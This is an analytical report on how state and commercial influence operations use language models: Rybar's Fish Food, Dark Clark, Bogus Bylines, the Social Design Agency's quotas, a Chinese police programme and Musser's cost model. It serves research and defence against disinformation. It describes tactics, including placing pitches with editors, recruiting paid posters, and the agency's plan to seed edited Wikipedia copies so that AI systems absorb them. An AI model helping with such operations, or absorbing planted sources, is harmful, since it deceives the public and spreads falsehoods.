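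Much of this work doesn't increase with the number of accounts. Once a system can run a hundred accounts, running a thousand mainly takes more accounts and computing power, whereas a troll factory would need roughly ten times as many account staff. The staff also need different skills. IntelEye needed engineers who could set up agents, and Sellek described nothing that required a person to write comments.

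Judging whether a campaign has worked is hard to automate. The simulated operators reviewed their own engagement figures and adjusted their strategy, so agents can do some of an analyst's work. But once the operators knew who their teammates were, well over nine in ten of their re-shares were of each other's posts. A system that counted every re-share as success would mostly be measuring its own activity. Somebody has to decide which reactions matter to the client and check that they come from real people. At IntelEye, it was Sellek who concluded that the agents' comments had achieved little.

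According to the officials, agents replaced people in writing posts and running accounts, since nobody was directing each action. These were new campaigns, so they don't show that any existing troll factory dismissed its writers. Other operations still used people for this kind of work. The Iranian network that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, a few weeks after the New York Times article, relied on operators to plant articles under the names of invented Western journalists.

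## Reaching a real audience

A language model can write a post and an agent can publish it, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will see it. Platforms show a new post mainly to the account's followers, then to other people if the first viewers react. An account with a dozen followers has hardly any first viewers, so its posts usually reach no one else.

Operators therefore need an account that already has a following, a news outlet with its own readers, or a person whom others already listen to. They can also pay for advertisements, as the Internet Research Agency did, or comment under a popular account's posts and hope that its followers read the comments. After Rolling Stone Argentina published a critical article about Konstantin Rudnev, the "Trolling Stone" campaign attacked the article in comments under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music, according to OpenAI. Most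 of the campaign's other comments were on articles it had generated itself, where few outsiders would see them.

Each of these routes depends on people outside the operation, so software has taken over less of the work of reaching an audience than of writing or running accounts. An operator can produce more text at any time, but can't make an editor accept it or a stranger follow the account. Programs can buy likes and have bots repost each other, which makes a post look popular without adding readers. The best evidence that software might eventually do more is that the Iranian campaign's agents built up a following in 2026, if most of those followers were real people.

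OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the influence operations it covered had not significantly increased their audiences through OpenAI's services. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and by then worked for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators produce more text and translate it better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying that its product helped propagandists little, but its later reports include some figures that help to test the claim.

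### One prompt, six accounts

In February 2026, OpenAI described a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X whose name means "fisherman". It called the operation "Fish Food" because the accounts supplied Rybar with content. The users typically prompted in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of these posts appeared on Rybar's own channels and website. The main user also ordered batches of short English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the comments reached those accounts, some of which also posted material its models had not written.

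For one of these batches, the user generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | over 150,000 | 57 |
| Followers of the account, January 2026 | over 600,000 | 827 |

The same model wrote both tweets in response to the same request, so the use of AI can't explain why one got about 2,600 times as many views as the other. The difference in followers is a much better explanation, though it may not be the whole one. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but it also got roughly 25 views per hundred followers, compared with seven for the smaller account. Reposts could account for some of that gap. An operator with only accounts like the smaller one would need about 2,600 posts to match the views of the most successful tweet, and many of those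 views would come from the same people.

Six tweets are too few to show how much each extra follower adds to a tweet's views. The tweets also differed in wording, and the operators may have given the best one to the biggest account. The accounts probably differed in other ways, such as how active their followers were. OpenAI chose this batch as an illustration, and other batches may have had a less striking pattern. OpenAI said only that follower counts were "more likely" than the use of AI-generated text to have determined the views. The comparison included no human-written tweets, so it can't show whether people would have done better than the model. To find out, somebody would have to assign human-written and AI-generated tweets to accounts at random, over many batches.

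Rybar had an audience before it used ChatGPT to write. Its main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and many of the other accounts that posted the operation's text had tens of thousands of followers. The main user also had ChatGPT translate a list of services Rybar could sell to clients, including running X and Telegram accounts, paid publications in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another document proposed a team to interfere in an election, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these proposals.

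The Breakout Scale ranks operations by the kind of barrier they have crossed, so a higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category Three because it spread widely on social media but no mainstream outlet took it up. Trolling Stone got a low Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles, though OpenAI couldn't confirm how the campaign had got them accepted. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and single-digit engagement on their posts. One Fish Food tweet may well have reached more people than all of those posts combined.

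### Dark Clark

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two operations that used fake organisations or fake journalists to reach people. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", operated in several Latin American countries, including Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. It mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and sometimes intervened in local politics. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content.

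The operation's front was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Its supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work without revealing the Russian connection. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

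OpenAI inferred that the operators controlled the centre, rather than just observing or working for it, because their reports discussed pay scales and whom to hire or dismiss. The centre was the most complex front identity the company had disrupted, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI had exposed in August, used copied articles and the names of real experts without their knowledge. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had ever heard of it. Anyone who contacted them could have discovered the deception, whereas a reporter who contacted the Social Research Center's staff would have found people who believed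 in the organisation and did the research they said they did. Hiring real staff cost money, but it gave the front credibility that a model can't generate.

The contribution of the centre's research to the campaign is less clear. The false stories that attracted the most notice came from forgeries. Johnson describes a TikTok video claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit its citizens to fight for Ukraine, and a fake recording in which the Ukrainian consul insulted Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released another fake recording, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water supply. The government issued a denial. ChatGPT did help with the forgeries, since the operators had it write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings,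 according to Antoniuk.

The operators claimed that in May they had posed as the regional education directorate of Lima, Peru, and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. Russian propaganda has long used Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state, and many Poles also have bitter memories of his movement. The operators reported that some schools held the events and sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed that stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. Some of the stories quoted a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

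A language model could easily write such an email, but so could any competent clerk. If the operators' account is true, the email worked because the schools thought it came from an office they had to obey. Teachers then held the events and journalists covered them, though none of them worked for the operation. The politician who responded had no reason to suspect that Russians had arranged it all.

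OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, its first at that level. The European politician's response is enough to justify that rating. If the schools held the events, one could argue for Category Six, but the evidence that they did comes mainly from the operators. The operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against accepting their claims of impact at face value.

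Dark Clark may be connected to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the former owner of the Internet Research Agency. Its operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to his influence network, far more than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that the Argentine president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman adds that the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices in July showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude. Neither that group nor OpenAI established that Politology ran Dark Clark.

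### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists to get articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran into real publications. Its operators, prompting mostly in Persian, had ChatGPT improve long English articles and write emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found that about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets had published or republished almost 100 articles under these names. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, according to Antoniuk. The operation therefore placed an average of six or seven a month, about one for each invented journalist, whereas a commenting bot produces more items than that in an hour.

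The same operators also generated comments in English and Persian for social media, but these got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. The operators, model and general subject were the same, so the ratings differed largely because of who published the text.

But a published article doesn't necessarily have many readers. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, most of whom probably never saw the operation's work, and Johnson notes that the stories often got few comments or reactions. Some articles also didn't have to get past an editor. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review contributions before publication, according to Bot Mutiny. Another outlet, Middle East Monitor in Britain, did not respond when the American broadcaster NPR asked about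 the articles.

OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial contractor but could not identify the company or its client. An article with a byline and a link is useful to a contractor even if few people read it, because a client can see it.

### The pattern across 30 operations

In the two and a half years to October 2026, OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found operations that got their material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Few of the 30 were rated above Category Two. The ratings of operations from 2026 show this pattern.

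| Operation | How its material reached people | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | New X accounts with few or no followers | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media comments | 2 |
| Fish Food | Established accounts on X and Telegram | 3 |
| Trolling Stone | Argentine regional news sites | 4 |
| No Bell | African news sites | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Small and medium-sized international outlets | 4 |
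| Dark Clark | Forgeries that drew press coverage and official denials | 5 |

Part of this pattern follows from how the scale is defined. An operation that places an article in a real newspaper will normally rank above one that stays on social media, however many people see each. Testing the pattern properly would require comparing numbers of readers, which OpenAI rarely has for articles.

The operations also differ in more than their choice of outlet. Whoever can run a research centre or maintain seven journalists for over a year probably has more money and experience than someone posting from new accounts, and might do better whichever method they used. Bogus Bylines is more informative than most comparisons between operations because the same people tried both methods.

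Publication by a real outlet has advantages that view counts don't measure. The article appears in searches for its subject, and other writers can cite it without knowing who wrote it. A reader who would distrust an anonymous account may accept the same claim from a newspaper. Operators evidently think this is worth the effort, since Russia was already placing invented experts in African media before ChatGPT existed.

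### Whether attention is the limit

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier gave the fullest version of the sceptical argument in *Misinformation reloaded?*, a 2023 article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They considered three fears about generative AI: that it would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to individuals.

They answer the first fear by arguing that a shortage of false content never limited its reach. The internet already held far more of it than anyone could read, and most people saw very little. A small minority consumed most of it, largely because they distrusted mainstream sources or had strong political loyalties, and they could already find as much as they wanted. Another million articles would therefore have little effect unless more people wanted to read them or someone found a way to show them to people who didn't.

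On quality, they pointed out that people who spread falsehoods could already write plausible text and edit pictures, but often did not bother. A genuine photograph with a false caption can be enough. A message tailored to one person still has to reach that person, and its author needs accurate information about them. Studies of targeted political advertising had also found fairly small effects.

Much of what has happened since supports their point about volume. Models wrote comments in bulk for the Tech and Tariffs and Bogus Bylines operations, and hardly anyone responded. The videos in the Chinese police campaign against Sanae Takaichi had single-digit view counts. DCWeekly's story about Volodymyr Zelensky's yachts did spread, and members of Congress were among the people who repeated it.

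The argument is weaker where people have fewer sources to choose from. Much of the research behind it comes from the United States and Western Europe. In occupied Ukraine, many people depend on Telegram channels for local news. Comments under those channels' posts reach readers who weren't looking for propaganda and can't easily get news elsewhere. The bots there already had an audience, so cheap text was more useful to them than to an operation starting with an account with no followers.

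### Writing to the people who have an audience

Simon, Altay and Mercier focused mainly on text for the general public. But operators also write to editors, influencers and possible recruits, and these messages may affect how many people the public text reaches. If so, supply and distribution are less separate than the sceptics suggest.

Bogus Bylines is the clearest example. An Iranian operator who writes awkward English will struggle to get an English-language editor to accept an article, even if the argument suits the publication. A model can correct the English and write the covering email. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the operation produce text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

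Using a language model to write also lets an operator make more attempts. Suppose an editor accepts one pitch in fifty. Someone who can write 20 has about a one-in-three chance of placing anything, while someone who sends 500 can expect about ten acceptances. The general public would hardly notice ten more articles among millions, but they could move an operation that had no access to the press from Category One to Category Four.

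This advantage may not last. If every contractor sends 500 polished pitches, editors with limited time will probably ignore more of them or deal only with writers they know. Polished prose used to be weak evidence that a contributor was who they claimed to be, and it is now even weaker. An editor who asks for a video call or checks a writer's previous employment can stop an operation that has only good text, though small outlets often lack the staff to do this.

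Influencers are another target, such as the YouTuber in OpenAI's account of the data-centre campaign. A model makes it easy to give each invented correspondent a different background and voice. An influencer still decides whether to act on the messages, and a busy one may never read them.

It is hard to say how much any of this adds to what people could do alone. OpenAI has not published an acceptance rate for Bogus Bylines' pitches, and there is no comparable set of pitches that the operators wrote without help. In OpenAI's view, both October operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. That description fits assistance rather than replacement, and Dark Clark hired more people while using AI.

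### Paid recruits in Moldova

Some operations recruit people to post for them. In September 2025, shortly before Moldova's parliamentary election, the BBC published an investigation by an undercover reporter who had joined a secret Russian-funded network. The network offered her 3,000 Moldovan lei a month, about $170, to post on TikTok and Facebook against the pro-European governing party. She and 34 other recruits attended online seminars and took tests on them. Organisers then gave them themes for posts, including baseless claims that the government planned to rig the vote and that President Maia Sandu was involved in child trafficking.

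The recruits posted from their own accounts. The organisers taught them to write the posts with ChatGPT, but warned them against using too much AI because the posts had to feel natural. Unlike the Telegram bots that imitated local people in comments on Moldovan politics during the same months, the recruits were locals, and may have had friends and relatives who would see a post simply because they knew its author. Platforms also find it harder to justify removing a real person's account than an invented one.

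ChatGPT made this workforce easier to recruit because it could turn a theme into a finished post. The Moldovan network could use people who had accounts, some spare time and a willingness to take the money, even if they wrote poorly or knew little about politics. These recruits posted largely as themselves, whereas the Internet Research Agency paid its staff to write as invented people.

The BBC linked at least 90 TikTok accounts to the network, some of them posing as news outlets, and counted more than 23 million views since January. That is nearly ten views for each of Moldova's roughly 2.4 million inhabitants, although many people will have watched repeatedly or from abroad. The count covers the whole network, so it doesn't show how much the recruits' personal accounts contributed or whether posts written with ChatGPT did better than the others. The governing party kept its majority in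 the election, but this doesn't show whether the campaign changed any votes, since nobody knows what the result would have been without it.

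## Planning, supervising and reporting

Organisers gave the Moldovan recruits their themes, and presumably had to account to somebody for the money. Any operation with a paying client has similar office work. The client sets an aim, and managers turn it into tasks and quotas. Operators report what they have done, and managers combine their reports into one for the client, who uses it to decide whether to keep paying. Most of this work is reading and writing documents, which language models do well.

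### Who gives the orders at the Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow public relations firm that runs influence operations for the Kremlin. Its best-known campaign, Doppelgänger, has published false stories on copies of real news sites, such as Germany's Bild, since 2022. Journalists obtained about 3,000 of the agency's files in 2024 and a smaller set in 2026.

Senior officials set the aims. Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of Russia's Presidential Administration, led the first meeting about the project in April 2022, according to FBI findings cited in dekoder's *Nuklearpsychose erzeugen* (2026). He asked for a "nuclear psychosis" and told those present to exaggerate everything. By the end of June the campaign was running in Germany, Italy and Britain.

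An official named Sofia Zakharova supervises the work. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes chats from a workplace messaging system that both the agency and the Presidential Administration used. Zakharova handled funding and received project reports and plans. She also reported to colleagues, and once put the chance of placing a retired American general's experts in Israeli media at 90%. In another chat she wrote that they were waiting for the go-ahead from "SVK", Kiriyenko's initials.

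Planning also requires research. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the 2024 files and discussed them in Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*. He said that 20 to 25 of the agency's slightly more than 100 staff worked in teams that monitored the press, Telegram and social media in the target countries, which is how the agency knew that Germans were arguing about heating bills.

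Rid found only one mention of AI in those files, a memo from June 2023 telling staff to run memes through "the GPT Chat" in the styles of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. He assumed that the staff also used AI for some other things. *Putin's “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026), an October 2026 investigation for the Russian news site The Insider, reports that the team's political strategists used AI to identify each country's most sensitive issues. That is much the same job as the monitoring teams', but Lyndell also describes a team of hundreds, including Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, the university that trains Russian diplomats.

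### Quotas that a model can fill

In Explainer's *The Return of the “Doppelganger”*, a former Doppelgänger writer, "Sasha", says that the writers at first criticised European governments and chose their own topics. Later, they received about five "content plans" a month from their superiors. Sasha worked out who the employer was because one plan, which presented right-wing parties as parties of peace, exactly matched a point in the leaked minutes of an SDA meeting.

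Some orders were much vaguer. In June 2024, a manager told an operative to "come up with something" that would discredit the Paris Olympics. The manager suggested guides to protecting oneself from terrorism and infections but left the operative to invent the story.

One of the files leaked in 2026 lists the agency's projects for the year. *Projects 2026*, a translation on Khodorkovsky's blog, gives monthly targets.

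| Project | Monthly target |
|---|---|
| Fake think tank with four websites | 230 texts, 500 images, 300 social media posts |
| Influencing circles of opinion leaders | 2,000 social media messages |
| Tracking French opposition figures | 1,000 republished posts, 5 overviews |
| "AI News" for France | 90 video clips, each adapted for six platforms |
| "Russian Wave", sites in three languages | 400 articles, 800 translated and adapted articles, 500 illustrations |
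| News site for Armenian voters in Russia | 400 articles, 500 illustrations, 10 videos |
| Copies of Wikipedia for Germany and Armenia | 100 edited articles each |

The articles, translations and edits add up to about 2,000 texts a month, not counting social media posts. Many need little original thought. For instance, the fake think tank's sites would mostly publish summaries of real institutes' reports on convenient topics.

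The targets all measure output, not readership. Managers used to be able to judge effort by whether staff met such a quota, because 400 articles took someone many days to write. Once a model can write them in an afternoon, meeting the quota shows only that someone ran the model. Managers can raise the quota, but it still won't measure how many people read the articles.

The file also sets a monthly target of 500 for "training" six AI platforms on the edited Wikipedia articles. The agency can't train another company's model directly, so this probably means putting the articles where AI companies or their chatbots will find them. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, see the plan as part of a move towards controlling the sources that search engines and language models use. They also found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, created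 in January 2026, which a web host had since suspended. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, one of the agency's main targets, won the June election decisively.

The agency has sometimes had targets for results. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) reports that in 2023 the agency's team for Israel had two months to get mainstream Israeli media to discuss a post-war settlement for Ukraine and possible replacements for Volodymyr Zelensky. Such a target is closer to what a client wants, but journalists were likely to discuss both subjects anyway, so the team could have claimed success without having done anything.

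### China's "cyber special operations"

The fullest account of an operation's office work comes from the ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi. This user also had ChatGPT edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against foreign politicians and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI was therefore reading an official's own description of the programme, presumably written for superiors, and the official had reasons to make it look good.

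In one draft, the user wrote that 300 operators in their province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms. Other drafts mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI concluded that the programme had at least hundreds of staff, but did not try to estimate a national total. The user also claimed that the programme ran thousands of accounts and was active on more than 300 foreign platforms. At different times, the drafts referred to more than 100 tactics, grouped under headings such as manipulating narratives and exerting psychological pressure.

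According to the user, staff used AI to monitor discussions, profile targets, translate, write posts and prepare internal documents. They mostly used open-weight models on their own machines. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. That could mean anything from a trial to daily use. The user described AI as working alongside the operators and gave no sign that it had reduced their number.

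Much of the pressure on critics happened offline. The user described police interrogating a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Officers might also make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if local people had made them. Operators abroad supposedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law.

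OpenAI looked for public traces of what the user described and found some, but a trace of a campaign doesn't prove who ran it.

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Operators spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | The rumour did spread in August 2023, with fake obituaries and gravestones. |
| They filed thousands of reports against the critic Hui Bo, and X restricted his account | X had restricted the account, but OpenAI could not confirm the reports. |
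| They impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts in Hui Bo's name all dated from 5 December 2024. |
| They built a website exposing personal details of over 20 dissidents | The site existed, and OpenAI had linked it to a Chinese operation in 2024. |
| Teams in the province tried out locally run AI models | OpenAI could not confirm this. |

The claims about staff numbers, the interrogation and the disguises also come only from the user. Platforms might be able to check some of the online claims, but they can't check what the police did in a Chinese town.

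The campaign against Takaichi shows that one model's refusal may achieve little. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, and in mid-October 2025 the user brought ChatGPT a six-part plan, which it refused to help with. Operators would post negative comments about her, write to Japanese politicians posing as unhappy foreign residents, stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, direct anger at American tariffs and spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

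At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report to polish. It covered the first five subjects and left out Inner Mongolia, and it claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. The user had already worked out the main ideas before consulting ChatGPT, so the refusal deprived the operation of only some advice. OpenAI can't tell whether another model supplied it. The platforms did more damage, since by the user's count they removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

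The user was sometimes frank about results. In one update, the user reported that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares may have come from the operation's own accounts. The number of posts could still look respectable to a superior who ignored how few had drawn a response.

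OpenAI took some of the other claimed effects more seriously. According to the user, harassment had made some dissidents post less or give up entirely. That would be a success even if the public never saw the posts, because they were aimed at the dissidents. Li Ying and Hui Bo, at least, still had active accounts at the end of November 2025.

### Daily updates from Pakistan

The managers of the Internet Research Agency could watch their staff on CCTV. The organisers of "Trolling Stone", the campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, had people working in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably in Argentina and Kazakhstan too. The instructions sent to the contractor in Pakistan therefore required daily progress updates and 20 posts a day from each fake account, about four times the Internet Research Agency's leaked target for each Twitter account.

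The contractor asked ChatGPT for help in carrying out the instructions. ChatGPT also translated a set of instructions for a Russian-speaking user, including how to make the accounts look convincing. In both cases it did a supervisor's paperwork, and organisers who don't need an interpreter can more easily hire whoever is cheapest. The organisers still chose the contractor and decided how much work to demand.

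OpenAI thought the campaign was designed more to look popular than to become popular. A contractor could meet the daily quota by commenting under the campaign's own articles. An organiser in another country who read that every account had made its 20 posts would learn almost nothing about whether any Argentinian had seen them.

Scam centres have similar paperwork. A network that OpenAI traced to Cambodia tricked Indonesian men into paying for a fake dating service, and its staff had ChatGPT translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. ChatGPT also wrote daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. Supervisors used ChatGPT to compare departments' performance.

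Managers of a scam can catch a worker who exaggerates by checking whether the money has arrived. There is no comparable check when a troll factory tells its client that it has changed German opinion.

### Why the reports exaggerate

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The client (the principal) pays a contractor (the agent) to do something that the client can't easily observe. Only the contractor knows how many of the likes came from its own bots, so the client has to rely on its reports. If reporting better results brings a bigger budget, the contractor has an incentive to exaggerate, and honest contractors may lose work to those that do.

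The SDA's internal reports fit this description. In 2025, a fake news video claimed that Zelensky had bought his mother a flat in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) describes a report on the video's success, written within days. The internal report estimated that the story could have reached 86 million views worldwide, but credited the project's 19 contractors with only a little over 10 million.

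The smaller number is plausible. Two of the posts that RFE/RL found on X had about 2 million and 1.5 million views, though the accounts may not have belonged to the contractors. Nobody could verify the 86 million. It may include the audience of every outlet or account that mentioned the story. Summaries can also easily omit the words "could have reached". Laine and colleagues give 86 million as the number of views claimed in the same report.

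The agency's figure for comments is harder to believe. CEPA's *We’re Winning, Say Russia’s Fake News Manufacturers* cites a total from the 2024 leak of 33.9 million social media comments in the first four months of that year, or about 280,000 a day. If a hundred employees had done nothing but comment, each would have needed to post one every ten seconds for eight hours a day, with no days off. Yet Rid concluded from the timestamps in the agency's posting logs that people were doing the work. They posted a comment, took a screenshot and filed it, with the irregular delays and mistakes one would expect. Either bots or outside contractors posted nearly all the comments, or someone invented much of the total.

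Press coverage is the agency's favourite evidence of its success. Rid found a spreadsheet of 163 press reports about its work, and in some documents the staff boasted of being exposed before giving any figures for what they had done. They translated extracts from the coverage into Russian and pasted in the newspapers' logos, sometimes translating those too. The first sentence of an internal video they made for the Presidential Administration mentions Doppelgänger, the name outsiders had given them. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe the video's star, the agency's head Ilya Gambashidze, sitting at a computer in a hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops" while captions advertise "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks".

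The practice continued after the 2024 leak. A report on nine pigs' heads left outside mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris in September 2025 ends with a long list of news articles about them. Fact-checks also count as coverage. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* notes that reports on the false stories about Zelensky and Pashinyan put special emphasis on how widely the debunkings had spread.

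Contractors can also take credit for other people's work. Lyndell found a folder of press cuttings that the agency had compiled for the Presidential Administration under the name of the Doppelgänger group. It included reposts of DCWeekly's story about Zelensky's yachts. Lyndell attributes the story to Doppelgänger, but gnidaproject describes DCWeekly's founder, John Mark Dougan, as a key contractor at about that time for Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation. The two groups may have worked together, or the agency may have claimed Storm-1516's work as its own. Rid found the agency's claims of credit so poorly supported that he would not accept them as proof that it had done the work.

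News coverage of the campaigns can serve the client even if nobody believes the propaganda, so the client is not simply being fooled. One message in the 2026 leak gives a goal of the campaigns as helping Russia "maintain the image of a superpower", and a newspaper article about sinister Russian propagandists serves that goal. Rid similarly argues that a firm of about a hundred people had a real effect because Western countries were so afraid of it. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a study of the 2024 files, conclude that outsiders overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position.

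Gambashidze wrote in a report to the Presidential Administration that in two years Doppelgänger had become the only way to influence the Western public without being labelled Russian propaganda. Western media and governments had in fact been calling it Russian propaganda for most of that time. The Insider's journalists judged that most of the group's activities had failed.

All of this exaggeration was possible without language models, and nobody has shown that reports have become less truthful since operators started using them. But models make a convincing report much quicker to produce. Translating 163 press articles, summarising them and arranging the results under headings once took days, and ChatGPT can do most of it in minutes. The Chinese official used it for this sort of polishing, and Dark Clark's operators used it mainly for reports to a superior.

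The client can also use a model, for instance to check whether each article on a list really mentions the campaign. That would catch careless lies, but it would not help much with the contractor's view counts, because the model would have no other figures to check them against. A sceptical client needs data from the platforms or an independent survey of the target audience, and a government would find it hard to get either without revealing its interest.

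### Authority, trust and liability

A language model can take over a large part of the reading. The SDA's monitoring teams made up about a fifth of its staff. Current models can follow foreign news, translate it and pick out the arguments quickly and well. They are equally capable of drafting content plans, assigning topics, counting posts and writing monthly reports. If the Chinese official's account is accurate, models already did some of this work for a provincial police force. Somebody who knows the country should still check the analysis, but that takes far fewer people than reading everything.

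Approval takes the least time, but a person has to give it. When Zakharova waited for Kiriyenko's go-ahead, she needed someone with the authority to commit the state's money and take the blame if a stunt in Paris caused a diplomatic crisis, rather than help in judging the plan. A model can write the recommendation, and Kiriyenko may follow it without reading closely, but the permission still has to come from him. The same is true lower down, for a manager who tells a contractor that the client has agreed to pay.

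Some tasks require official powers. A police officer can summon a suspect for questioning, and a landlord may listen to an accusation because the officer making it can cause trouble. DeepSeek can draft the accusation, but it is only an anonymous message unless an officer backs it.

Liability also gives an operation reasons to use people or to avoid them. When the SDA planned to deface a Paris monument to Charles de Gaulle, it expected that the police would probably arrest the perpetrators, so the plan required recruits who believed they were working for Ukraine. But employees can be sanctioned. In May 2026 the United Kingdom sanctioned 49 people who worked for the agency, including writers, translators and video makers. Replacing a translator with a model leaves one fewer person to sanction, though whoever orders the translations can still be sanctioned.

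Judging whether staff can be trusted is perhaps the hardest task to hand over to a language model, as the aftermath of the 2024 leak showed. Zakharova wrote questions for Gambashidze and for Nikolay Tupikin, who was responsible for security. She wanted to know why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings and whether he had planned to share them. She asked both men whether they worked for foreign intelligence. By June 2025, a colleague was reporting Gambashidze's movements to her and had told her that he had been in the office less often in recent weeks.

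## Costs and staff numbers

A troll factory can save money with a language model only on the work the model takes over. The cost of writing is the easiest to estimate, because leaked quotas and job advertisements show roughly what operations paid for each human-written post. The total saving depends on how many staff hours went into writing and on what managers do with the hours saved.

### Musser's cost model

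*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares three ways of producing short social media posts. People can write everything, people can review a model's drafts, or the model can post without review.

The labor costs come from press reports about Russian operations. Job advertisements by the Internet Research Agency from 2014 and 2015 offered $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. In 2022 a reporter applied to Cyber Front Z, which was apparently linked to the agency. Cyber Front Z offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments a shift. Older reports implied only five or six tweets an hour. Musser therefore ran 10,000 simulations, with the wage set at random between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and output between 5 and 25 posts an hour. In the simulations, a human-written post cost 44 cents on average, with a range of 6 cents to $1.91.

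In the simulations, a reviewed post costs (w/(αL) + F)/p. Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing, F is the model's fee per draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable as written or after a light edit. Dividing by p accounts for the rejected drafts, since a reviewer has to read 1/p drafts on average to get one post.

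On average, reviewing a model's drafts became cheaper than writing posts by hand once 25% of the drafts were usable. The 95% range was wide, from 12% to 51%, mostly because nobody knows how much faster reviewing is. If 75% of drafts were usable, an operation would save about two-thirds of its writing costs, or $3 million over ten million posts (range $430,000 to $9.4 million). Musser's averages imply the following totals.

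| Method | Cost of ten million posts |
|---|---|
| People write everything | about $4.4 million |
| People review drafts, 75% of them usable | about $1.4 million |
| The model posts without review | about $0.1 million |

Most of the saving comes from having staff review a model's posts instead of writing their own. Stopping the reviews as well would add less than half that saving, and the operation would risk posting something absurd.

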